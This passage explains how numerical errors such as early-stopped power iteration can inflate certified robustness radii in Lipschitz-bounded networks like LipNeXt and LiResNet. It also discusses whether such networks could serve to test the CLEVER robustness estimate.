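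Power iteration is a common source of error because it approaches a layer's norm from below. If it stops early and underestimates the norm of each of ten layers by 1%, the product is about 10% too small and every radius is about 10% too large. Lai and colleagues warn that approximations in two earlier orthogonal designs can also push a layer's norm above 1. LipNeXt trains with approximate updates and 16-bit arithmetic, and corrects its matrices once per pass through the data.

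An attack can expose such errors. If it changes the prediction within a certified radius, either the proof or the code is wrong.

### Could these networks test CLEVER?

Lai et al. and Hu et al. judge their networks by certified accuracy, not CLEVER scores, and it is unclear whether anyone has computed CLEVER on a Lipschitz-bounded network. If a network has a proved constant of 1, no margin can have a local constant above √2, so a correct CLEVER score can't be below margin/√2 unless the cap at the sampling radius R lowers it. An uncapped score below that value would mean the Weibull fit had overestimated the constant. An attack's distance for the same image gives an upper limit on a correct score. Since the two limits differ by a factor of only about 2 on networks like LiResNet, checking CLEVER against them would be a much stricter test than the earlier comparisons on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

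It would be an easy test of CLEVER's sampling, though. If every layer preserves the gradient's length, the gradient norm is close to √2 almost everywhere, so nearly any random point lands in a steep region. A good result would therefore be weak evidence that CLEVER works on networks whose steepest regions are small and rare. Networks with norm-limited ReLU layers would be a more informative test, because their gradients vary more from point to point and the certified radius can still serve as a check.
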